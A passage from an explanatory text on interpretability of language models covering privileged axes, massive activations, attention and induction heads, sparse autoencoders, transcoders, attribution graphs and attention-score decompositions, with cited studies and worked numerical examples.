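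Pairs trained with Muon, a newer optimizer, drifted apart no more than a tiny random disturbance would cause. According to *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026), developers increasingly use Muon to train large language models. Privileged axes may therefore be weaker in some newer models, and findings from models trained with Adam need checking before anyone applies them to newer ones.

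### Massive activations

The most extreme values in the stream, called massive activations, exceed typical ones by several orders of magnitude and occur at only a few token positions, often at attention sinks. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied them in models that alternate linear attention with softmax attention. The values peaked just before each softmax layer, and in models with more softmax layers they persisted between the peaks. In ordinary transformers, they stay fairly stable across most of the middle layers. The pattern recurred in 12 public models with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters. In a small model trained for the study, a peak was visible after the first billion tokens.

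These coordinates matter to performance. When Su and colleagues deleted only the four largest coordinates at the input to each softmax layer, average accuracy over eleven benchmarks fell by between 21.9% and 63.6%, depending on the model.

The four coordinates need not stand for anything a person could name. When a vector contains a massive activation, that entry largely determines the number that normalization divides the whole vector by. Suppose a stream of 1,280 coordinates has one entry of 1,000 and all the others are 1 or −1. The root mean square is about 28, so RMSNorm shrinks the small entries to about 0.036 in size. If a researcher deletes the large entry, the next layer receives the small ones as 1 or −1, about 28 times their usual size. This change of scale may cause some of the lost accuracy. Outliers also carry little information about the content of a particular text if, as *QUIK*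 reports, they occupy the same coordinates of a layer whatever the dataset.

### Comparing native and rotated axes

Kurtosis shows that some axes are unusual in size, but not whether they are also unusual in what they respond to. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied this second question in 12 language models from six families in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. Nine are transformers, comprising Pythia-160M and eight models with up to 3 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. The other three are Mamba models, which process text without attention.

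The method compares a model's stream with a target, such as another model's stream. Both models process the same 627 sentences. For each target coordinate, the researchers use a subset of the sentences to find the first model's most strongly correlated coordinate. They then measure each pair's correlation on held-out sentences and average the results over all target coordinates to get a score. Next they rotate the first model's stream at random and repeat the matching. A rotation preserves all distances between the sentences' vectors, so if the original axes were arbitrary, the score should stay the same.

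Very large activations could distort this comparison. A rotation spreads a huge coordinate over all the axes, so the rotated axes all start to resemble that coordinate and match the target worse. De Varda and colleagues found that a few tokens with enormous activations inflated their results, so they left out the first token of every sentence, and the last one if it was punctuation or a special token.

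The comparison between models paired Pythia-160M with each of the other 11 models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed. The average correlation was 0.27 with native axes and 0.25 with randomly rotated ones, a difference of 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). Native axes gave the higher correlation in all 12 pairs. The two Pythia-160M models had the highest correlation, at 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as it did for the other pairs.

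Brain recordings gave a similar result. Here the target was the activity of small volumes of tissue in the brain's language regions, measured by functional MRI while people read the same sentences. Rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other, and all 12 models scored lower after rotation in both. The correlations are low partly because the recordings are noisy. The analysis used the most reliable volumes, and even their activity correlated across sessions at only about 0.09 and 0.13.

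The third set of targets were linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant people find a word. The last column gives the score after de Varda and colleagues searched for the rotation that best matched the target, again measured on held-back examples.

| Feature | Native minus random | Models in which native was better | Score with the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
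| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.678 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.778 |
| Correct categories, such as caterpillars as insects | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.590 |
| Ratings of words on six senses | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.598 |
| Ratings of words' emotional qualities | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.603 |

For every target, including other models and brains, the best rotation beat the native axes in all 12 cases, and by a wide margin for models and features. A single rotation fitted to all the feature tasks at once scored almost the same, with no average changing by more than 0.015, so little of the advantage comes from fitting each feature separately. The stream therefore has axes that match these features well, but training has mostly not placed them along the coordinates.

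De Varda and colleagues call the native axes "partially canonical". In every model, a linear readout of the linguistic features also concentrated its weight on fewer coordinates with native axes than with rotated ones. Most of the effect develops in training. Across five sizes of Pythia model, the advantage of native axes averaged 0.003 before training, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the Adam optimizer may contribute, and that a coordinate may take on the tuning of feed-forward neurons if only a few of them supply most of its input. They tested neither explanation. Attention is unlikely to be the cause, because the Mamba models, which don't use attention, show the effect too.

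### What a gap of 0.02 justifies

The consistency of the gap is good evidence that the axes are not arbitrary. If rotation made no difference and the 12 pairs were independent, the chance of all 12 differences having the same sign would be 1 in 2,048. The pairs are not independent, since each includes a Pythia-160M, and an oddity of that model could affect them all. But the tests on brains and linguistic features also suggest that the axes are not arbitrary, and they do not depend on Pythia-160M in this way.

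The gap is small, however. A correlation of 0.27 corresponds to about 7% of the variance and one of 0.25 to about 6%, so knowing the native axes adds roughly one percentage point. Random axes reach 0.25 because the models represent the sentences in similar ways overall, and because the best of several hundred candidates will usually correlate with the target to some degree. Methods that ignore the axes can therefore capture nearly all the agreement between models. They miss a little real structure, though much less than someone would miss by studying only the coordinates.

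An average also doesn't show how the advantage is distributed. If the target has 768 coordinates, a gap of 0.021 could mean that every coordinate gains 0.021, or that 27 of them gain 0.6 and the rest gain nothing. In the second case, a few coordinates would be worth studying individually. The study also measured correlations without ablating any coordinates, so it doesn't show that the model uses the matched coordinates for the features they track.

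A claim about a particular coordinate therefore needs its own evidence. Suppose a researcher searches a stream of 768 coordinates and finds one that tracks plural nouns. The natural control is to rotate the stream at random several times and measure how well the best of the 768 rotated axes tracks plural nouns in the same texts each time. If the rotated axes do about as well, the model represents plurality somewhere in the stream, but the coordinate has no special connection to it.

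## Attention heads as units of interpretation

Rotating the stream or changing the basis inside a head leaves the head's attention weights unchanged, so whole heads are better candidates for units than coordinates are. Heads are also few enough for a researcher to study every one. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads, compared with 36,864 feed-forward neurons.

### Each head's contribution to the stream

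To show that joining the heads' results end to end is equivalent to adding up separate contributions, Elhage and colleagues cut the output matrix into blocks of columns, one for each head. For two heads with results $c^1$ and $c^2$,

$$W_o \begin{pmatrix} c^1 \\ c^2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} W_o^1 & W_o^2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} c^1 \\ c^2 \end{pmatrix} = W_o^1 c^1 + W_o^2 c^2.$$

If the results are single numbers, 2 and 3, this could look as follows:

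$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} = 2 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} + 3 \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 14 \\ -3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Heads in the same layer don't affect one another, so a researcher can remove any number of them and know exactly what disappears from the layer's output.

The softmax also singles out heads, much as the ReLU singles out hidden neurons. Each head has its own attention weights, so one generally can't replace two heads with mixtures of them and still compute the same function. The exception is a pair of heads that always have the same attention weights, whose outputs add up to what one larger head would write.

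### Where a head attends and what it copies

If we leave out the biases, the contribution of one head at position $t$ is

$$W_o c_t = \sum_u \alpha_{t,u}\, W_o W_v\, \hat{x}_u = \sum_u \alpha_{t,u}\, W_{OV}\, \hat{x}_u, \qquad W_{OV} = W_o W_v.$$

The attention weights $\alpha_{t,u}$ depend on the stored matrices only through $W_{QK} = W_q^\top W_k$, at least in models without rotary encoding. Elhage and colleagues therefore split each head into a query-key (QK) circuit, which determines where the head attends, and an output-value (OV) circuit, which determines what an attended token adds to the stream.

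In a model with a single attention layer and no feed-forward layers, one can read the circuits in terms of words. The matrix $W_u W_{OV} W_e$ gives the effect of each attended token on the logit of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries, so people can inspect only the largest. In one such model, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of 12 heads mainly copied, meaning they raised the logits of the tokens they attended to.

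The same equations that separate one head from another also allow a single head to have several jobs. Suppose a head attends to "keep" with a weight of 0.8 from both "in" and "at", and its OV circuit would add 2 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay" if that weight were 1. The head then adds 1.6 to the logit of the right word in "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", but it adds just as much to the wrong word in "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because what it copies from "keep" doesn't depend on the current word. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in trained one-layer models.

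### How an induction head works

The best-known heads are induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If a text contains A followed by B and later contains A again, an induction head makes B more likely to come next. In small models, this takes two heads in successive layers.

In the text A B C A, a previous-token head in an early layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the current position's residual stream. The residual stream at B then also contains the information that A came before. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the final A matches the key at B, because that key contains this information.

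| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A |
| Previous token, from the earlier head | none | A | B | C |
| Score with the query at position 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.007 | 0.980 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The induction head attends almost entirely to B, and its OV circuit raises B's logit. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because the keys of one head depend on the output of another.

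Neither head explains the behavior alone. Without the previous-token head, all four scores would be 0 and each position would get a weight of 0.25. Since A occurs twice, the induction head would then favor A instead of B. Without the induction head, the information that A came before B would stay at position 2 and not reach the position where the model makes its prediction. A researcher who studied only the previous-token head would see it attend one step back in every text, but would not see that it helps continue repeated sequences.

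Pairs of heads can also produce the same behavior through Q-composition, in which the earlier head changes the induction head's query instead of its keys. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of this in GPT-2. The earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and copies their position vectors, and the induction head then uses a query for the position one step later.

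Olsson and colleagues therefore define induction heads by their behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and it must raise that token's logit (copying). The label "induction head" thus describes how a head behaves on a test, not the mechanism behind that behavior. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the two heads are sufficient in a two-layer model, but the mechanism is more complex in larger models with feed-forward layers.

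### Induction heads and in-context learning

A language model predicts later tokens of a text better than early ones, because it has more context to draw on. Olsson and colleagues call this in-context learning and measure it as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. They proposed that induction heads might account for most of it, and tested the idea on 34 models with more than 50,000 head ablations.

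The first evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning was timing. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, in-context learning rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models showed neither change. But some other change in that period could have caused both, such as layers learning to use one another's outputs in general.

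They therefore changed the architecture so that one layer would be enough. In the modified models, every head mixes each key with the key before it:

$$k_j' = \sigma(a)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(a))\, k_{j-1},$$

where $a$ is a learned number for each head. This does the previous-token head's work in advance. One-layer models now developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. The result supports the proposed mechanism, though it shows more about what small models need than about what large ones use.

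Ablation gave the strongest evidence. In small models without feed-forward layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their full-scale models, and they rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models as "medium" and correlational.

Later work tested larger models and found that the answer depends on the measure. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model ten examples of a task followed by a new input, and measured its accuracy. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that the examples demonstrate. To find the function vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no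 longer showed the task, then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts and measured how much more likely the correct answer became.

At first, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads. But some heads scored high on both the induction and function vector tests. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2% of function vector heads, ablating induction heads in models above 1 billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random ones. Ablating function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

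The order was reversed on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used. In models with about 345 million parameters or more, ablating induction heads had a larger effect than ablating function vector heads, although the difference shrank as model size increased. The earlier result therefore still holds for loss at different positions, but it doesn't extend to learning a task from examples.

Models still need induction heads for tasks that depend on repeated patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating all of these heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance on synthetic sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters stayed above chance but did much worse than before. Ablating the same number of random non-induction heads made little difference.

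### Heads with several roles

Olsson and colleagues studied how induction heads in a 13-billion-parameter model behave on ordinary text. One of these heads also helped to translate. In a passage with the same sentence in English, French and German, it attended to the word in an earlier language that corresponded to the next word of the translation, even where the word order differed.

Another head matched patterns in a synthetic text. Each line contained a month or a color, then an animal or a fruit, and then a number from 0 to 3 that labeled the combination. "July bird" had the label 0, and "blue pear" had the label 3. When the model was about to predict a label, this head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category. Attention spread evenly over earlier lines would have put about 25% there. The same head scored 0.94 out of 1 for prefix matching on random repeated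 tokens, so a researcher who had tested it only on those would have called it a copying head.

Whether these heads have two jobs or one depends on the description. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a head might match tokens that are merely similar to earlier ones, which would make exact copying a special case of a more general job. That description fits both behaviors, but it's useful only if it predicts which tokens the head will treat as similar. The head used for both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" is a clearer case of several jobs, since combining them causes errors.

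A head's role can also change during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads had started out as induction heads, but saw no change in the opposite direction. They thought it less likely that such heads simply perform both jobs, because ablating function vector heads with low induction scores still hurt accuracy.

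### One role spread over several heads

A job can also involve several heads. Attention superposition is the hypothesis that a layer performs more attention jobs than it has heads by spreading some jobs across multiple heads. Suppose two heads help predict the last word of "keep in mind", "keep at bay" and "keep under wraps". When attending fully to "keep", head 1 adds 1 to the logit of "mind" and 0.6 to that of "wraps", while head 2 adds 1 to the logit of "bay" and 0.8 to that of "wraps". Any attention that doesn't go to "keep" goes to a sink.

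| Current word | Head 1's weight on "keep" | Head 2's weight on "keep" | "mind" | "bay" | "wraps" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| at | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| under | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

The right word has the highest logit in every row, but no single head is responsible for "keep under wraps". Without head 2, the word with the highest logit after "under" is "mind", and without head 1 it is "bay".

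In real models, it's easier to show that a function involves many heads than to show superposition. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) counted how many heads must be ablated to cause 80% of the possible damage to a model's ability to continue repeated random sequences. The counts were 22 and 28 in Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, but only 2, 6 and 6 in three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

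Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Ablating a shared set disrupts every head that uses it. Seven query heads share each set in the largest of these Qwen models, so six such ablations could disrupt up to 42 query heads. The smaller count doesn't necessarily mean fewer heads take part. The two families also differ in their training data and methods, and Venkatesh acknowledges that the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences from those of the architecture.

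The count also depends on the test. Venkatesh had to ablate 4 heads to cause 80% damage to fact recall in the largest Pythia model when testing all the facts it knew, but 93 when testing only the easier facts that two smaller Pythia models also knew. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports much smaller induction circuits, of 3 to 11 heads, in five models with up to 1 billion active parameters, and its figure for GPT-2 ranges from 3 to 6 depending on the threshold. The heads that perform a function can be fewer than the heads one must remove to stop it.

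A large number of heads doesn't prove superposition, because the heads may be redundant copies. Removing all but one would distinguish the two cases. A redundant copy could still do the job alone, whereas neither head in the "wraps" example can.

### Backup heads

Some heads take over a function only when the heads that normally perform it stop working. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went shopping, John gave a mango to", where the next word should be "Mary". Three "name mover" heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, the margin by which the model scored "Mary" above "John" fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, began to copy the name instead.

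Backup heads are another reason a small effect from ablation is hard to interpret. The sum of contributions doesn't reveal these heads, because it describes the model running on one text without ablation, and an ablation changes the input to every later layer.

Normalization can hide a head's importance even when no backup head takes over. Olsson and colleagues note that this matters when two heads do similar work. Suppose two heads each write (3, 0) to the residual stream and the rest of the model writes (0, 4). The total is (6, 4), and dividing by its length gives 0.83 for the first entry. Removing one head leaves (3, 4), whose normalized first entry is 0.6. The two heads' combined contribution has halved, but the first entry that the next layer receives has fallen by only 28%.

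### Attention weights as explanations

Researchers often display a head's attention weights as a map of which words influenced which. Two 2019 papers disagreed about whether such weights explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks with an attention layer on tasks such as text classification and question answering. They found that a word's attention weight often disagreed with two other measures of its importance, the gradient of the output with respect to that word and the change in the output when the word was removed. They also found that very different attention weights could often give nearly the same prediction.

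Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that changing the attention weights for one text at a time, while leaving the rest of the network alone, doesn't show that a trained model could work that way. They trained complete models to imitate the original predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the original ones. They then supplied each set of weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. The original weights helped this network more than the alternatives, which suggests that the original weights carry information about which words matter. On some tasks, uniform weights worked about as well as learned ones, so the learned weights could explain little about those predictions.

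Both papers have a point, but they use different standards. Jain and Wallace show that a set of attention weights need not be the only one compatible with a prediction, while Wiegreffe and Pinter show that the learned weights can still be informative. Neither result shows how to interpret a particular head in a transformer, where many layers of heads affect one another.

The induction head's attention map can be misleading because a token that receives almost no attention determines where the attention goes. At position 4, the first A receives an attention weight of only 0.007, but replacing it with D removes the match and lowers the weight on B from 0.98 to 0.25. Elhage and colleagues point out that gradients can also fail to reveal this influence. When an attention weight is close to 1, small changes to the key hardly affect it, so the gradient is small. If attention weights and gradients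 disagree, the gradients aren't necessarily right.

A large attention weight can also have little effect, because a token contributes its attention weight times its value vector. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a token with the value (0.1, 0) and 0.1 to a token with the value (3, 4). Their contributions are (0.09, 0) and (0.3, 0.4), with lengths of 0.09 and 0.5. The second token contributes more than five times as much with a ninth of the attention. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector before drawing a map. This removes most of the misleading attention to sinks.

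However, the length of a value vector depends on the basis inside the head. Halving every value vector and doubling the output matrix would not change what the head writes. A safer measure is the length of $W_{OV}\hat{x}_u$, the vector that the head would write if it gave the token its full attention. Even a long vector may point in a direction that later layers don't use, so finding out whether it matters requires an intervention.

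### Heads that feed context-sensitive neurons

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, describes a case in which the best unit is a group of heads. Six of the 12 heads in GPT-2 small's first layer spread their attention over a long stretch of text and depend only weakly on which tokens it contains. For such a head, the attention weight is approximately

$$\alpha_{t,u} \approx \frac{p_u\, e_u}{\sum_r p_r\, e_r},$$

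where $p_u$ depends on the position and $e_u$ on the token there. Because the sum in the denominator covers many tokens, it stays fairly stable from text to text. Gibson measures it once, on a "calibration text", and treats it as a constant.

The six heads also have similar positional patterns, so their contributions nearly merge into one, as they would for heads with identical attention weights. For a given current token and position, their combined contribution to the input of a feed-forward neuron becomes

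$$\sum_u p_u\, g(\text{token}_u),$$

where $g$ assigns each word in the vocabulary a fixed number, which one can compute from the model's weights and the calibration text. If four tokens have equal positional weights of 0.25 and the numbers 2, 0, 1 and −1, the heads add 0.5 to the neuron's sum. This is a weighted sum with fixed weights, so under these conditions the heads behave almost like ordinary synapses.

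Gibson used the formula to find hundreds of neurons that respond to the kind of text the model is processing. For one neuron, the words with the largest positive numbers included "London", "favour" and "centre", and those with the largest negative numbers included "color", "Texas" and "center". The neuron activates on text in Commonwealth English. It had not activated on the calibration text, so Gibson found it without first seeing an example that activated it.

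On 1,000 other texts, the formula's predictions had a median correlation of 0.95 with the six heads' actual contributions to such neurons, and left a median of 14% of the variance unexplained. The formula was less accurate on texts with an unusual share of common words such as "the", because these change the denominator. For example, it consistently underestimated the heads' contribution to a neuron that responds to religious texts on a passage from the Bible.

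The method shows where these neurons get their information, which a list of activating texts can't do. But the detailed tests cover only the first layer of one small model, where the heads' inputs are still plain tokens and positions. Rotary encoding makes the analysis harder, because a head's preference between two tokens can vary with their positions. Gibson suggests that a head might continue repeated sequences when the relevant token is at an odd position and do something else when it is at an even one. A preliminary look at Pythia models, which use rotary encoding, did not rule this out.

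## Learned features and weight components as units

Few heads resemble ordinary synapses as closely as the six that Gibson studied, and a neuron or a head may perform several functions or only part of one. Researchers have therefore built other units, some by fitting a second network to the model's activations and others by splitting up its weights. These units often have clearer meanings than neurons do, but they differ in how much they explain about attention.

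### Sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a vector from a few features in a long list, has a single hidden layer, usually much wider than the vector:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

Each hidden unit is a feature with an activation $f_i$, and the matching column of $W_d$ is the feature's direction $d_i$. If all directions have length 1, a standard loss is

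$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction, the sum penalizes the use of many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

In the earlier example of superposition, two neurons represented French text as (1, 0), legal text as (0, 1) and text about baseball as (0.6, 0.8). An autoencoder with these three directions can rebuild the baseball vector exactly in two ways, either with the French feature at 0.6 and the legal feature at 0.8, for a total of 1.4, or with the baseball feature alone at 1. The penalty favors the baseball feature because its total is lower. The encoder $f_i = \text{ReLU}(5\, d_i \cdot x - 4)$ activates only the matching feature for each of the three kinds of text.

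Like the threshold in that example, the encoder wrongly detects baseball in a text that is both French and legal. For the vector (1, 1), the three activations are 1, 1 and 3, and the reconstruction is (2.8, 3.4). The penalty also distorts activations that would otherwise be exact. With $\lambda = 0.1$, an activation of 0.95 for the baseball vector gives a slightly lower loss than the activation that reconstructs it perfectly.

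Each feature of the autoencoder is a neuron under the strict definition, since it applies a ReLU to one weighted sum, but the original model never computes it. The autoencoder decomposes only the activations, not the computation that produced them. If one model computed a set of vectors with attention and another looked them up in a table, the same autoencoder would fit both. An autoencoder fitted to an attention layer's output could show that a head had written something about France, but not why the head attended to "Paris".

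Feldhus and Kopf cite results by Smith and colleagues (2025) in which autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting properties. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations fitted to detect a property that researchers have already labeled. Autoencoders need no labels, so the result is stronger evidence against using them to detect known properties than against using them to find unknown ones.

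### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A transcoder comes closer to the computation because it predicts a feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a version developed at Anthropic, the cross-layer transcoder. A feature takes its input from the stream at one layer, but it can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the features $a^\ell$ and the predicted output $\hat{m}^\ell$ are

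$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{m}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger numbers unchanged. Training minimizes the squared error in the predicted outputs plus a penalty of $\lambda \tanh(c\, \|d_i\|\, a_i)$ for each feature, where $a_i$ is the feature's activation and $d_i$ is the vector of its outgoing weights. Since tanh levels off at 1, the penalty hardly grows once a feature is strongly active, so the total penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features.

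Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer test model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They then replaced all of the test model's feed-forward layers with its largest transcoder and left attention unchanged. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with at least 80% confidence, so the rate on ordinary text could differ.

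To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real layer's. They also hold the attention weights and normalization divisors at their values on that prompt, as Arora and colleagues did when ranking neurons. The corrected model then gives exactly the original output, and each feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and corrections. An attribution graph shows these contributions as edges.

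Suppose a feature with an activation of 2 writes a vector to the stream at the token "Sally". A later head gives this position an attention weight of 0.9, and its output-value circuit turns the vector into one that would add 1.5 to another feature's input per unit of activation. If normalization divides by 3, the edge between the two features is

$$2 \times \frac{0.9 \times 1.5}{3} = 0.9.$$

With the attention weight and divisor fixed, doubling the first activation doubles the edge's value. In the real model, it could also change where the head attends and how much normalization shrinks the vector, so the contributions of different features would depend on one another and could no longer simply be added together. Fixing these numbers lets an attribution graph meet the structural claim's requirement, but only for one prompt and with the corrections as unexplained inputs.

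On some prompts this is enough. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it added "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and these lead to features that promote "DAG".

On other prompts the graph leaves out the important step. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows edges from "Sally" features at the first mention to the output "Sally", which means only that the model wrote "Sally" because the word occurred earlier. An induction head attends to "Sally" because "Aunt" comes before it, but that information affects the attention weight, which the graph treats as fixed. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in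 many such cases.

### How far to trust the graphs

The corrections are also a limitation because they appear in the graph as error nodes, which affect other nodes but have no inputs or interpretation of their own. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the features behind the model's refusal came from.

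Matching the output doesn't guarantee that the graph shows the mechanism, so Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the original model and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72. They also made the same changes in the original model and in the corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore better as a source of hypotheses to test than as finished explanations.

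Cross-layer features make graphs shorter but can make them less accurate. With them, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for ordinary transcoders, which have separate features for each layer. For a prompt about Copenhagen, the ordinary version showed a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into features in the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, but it leaves out how Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened one another from layer to layer, which the ordinary version showed.

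The features also depend on how many the researcher asks for. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary (the list of available features) replaces a general feature with several narrow ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. The features became less general as the dictionary grew. To compensate, they group related features by hand, which makes the graph readable but makes the choice of units depend on the researcher's judgment. A smaller dictionary would split features less but capture less of the computation.

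Finally, a graph of active features can miss the effects of inactive ones. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people suppress features for declining to answer. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, one needs to know what kept the declining features off. Ameisen and colleagues found those features by comparing this prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", but that method requires knowing which comparison to make.

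### Attention scores as products of feature pairs

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address the missing step by expanding the attention scores. They train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so each vector becomes a sum of features, a bias and a reconstruction error. If $x_t$ supplies the query and $x_u$ the key, then, apart from the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$,

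$$s_{t,u} = x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_u = \sum_{i,j} f_i(x_t)\, f_j(x_u)\, \big(d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j\big) + \text{terms with a bias or error}.$$

Each pair of features contributes the product of their activations, multiplied by a number that depends only on stored weights. The sum of these contributions is the total input of a sigma-pi unit whose incoming signals are features. In models with rotary encoding, the number for each pair also depends on the distance between the tokens.

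For the second "Aunt" in the example, Kamath and colleagues found heads that look for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. With invented numbers, the score for "Sally" could be made up as follows:

| At the second "Aunt" | At "Sally" | Product of activations | Stored number | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" | Any name | 2 × 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| "Aunt" | Name of an aunt or uncle | 2 × 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
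| Bias | Any name | 1 × 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bias | Name of an aunt or uncle | 1 × 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Terms with an error | | | | 0.3 |
| Total | | | | 4.8 |

If the text also mentions Peter, who is not an uncle, his name scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. A softmax over these two positions gives "Sally" an attention weight of 0.96. Without the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name, the score of "Sally" falls to 1.8 and its weight to 0.57.

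Kamath and colleagues ran a similar test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from the keys at "Sally", but only in the 3 to 10% of heads that carried most of the information between the two positions. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". When they held the attention weights of all other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. They suspect that when those weights can change, later heads compensate, as backup heads do.

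Identifying the heads that link two features takes care because there can be many routes between them. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information can pass through each layer via one of the heads or straight along the residual stream, which gives $13^5 = 371{,}293$ routes through five layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by connecting only features in adjacent layers, so each edge passes through at most one layer of heads and each head's share is easy to calculate. However, connections through feed-forward layers are then nonlinear, whereas with transcoders they were linear.

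The method is most informative when the answer depends on where heads attend. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow and whether it is red. In both cases, much of the information that led to the answer came from fairly general features at "banana", but different heads carried it. One group of heads attended to "banana" when the color matched, and another group when it did not. Yellow features in the query and banana features in the key raised the attention scores of the first group and lowered those of the second, while red features did the reverse. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped check whether 18 + 5 = 23. A graph with fixed attention weights could not have explained these answers.

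However, the expansion stops at the score, and the softmax still makes positions compete for attention. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms for every position, but have no automatic way to find the competing ones that matter. There are also many terms, since two positions with 100 active features each give 10,000 feature pairs per head. Reconstruction errors are also a problem. In a multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues found that heads attended to a "correct answer" feature, but error nodes hid much of how the model had determined which answer was correct.

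*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for subspaces of the queries and keys that encode particular properties, such as a word's semantic category, instead of starting from features of the residual stream. Because an attention score is linear in the query, it can be split into a contribution from each subspace and a remainder that the subspaces don't explain.

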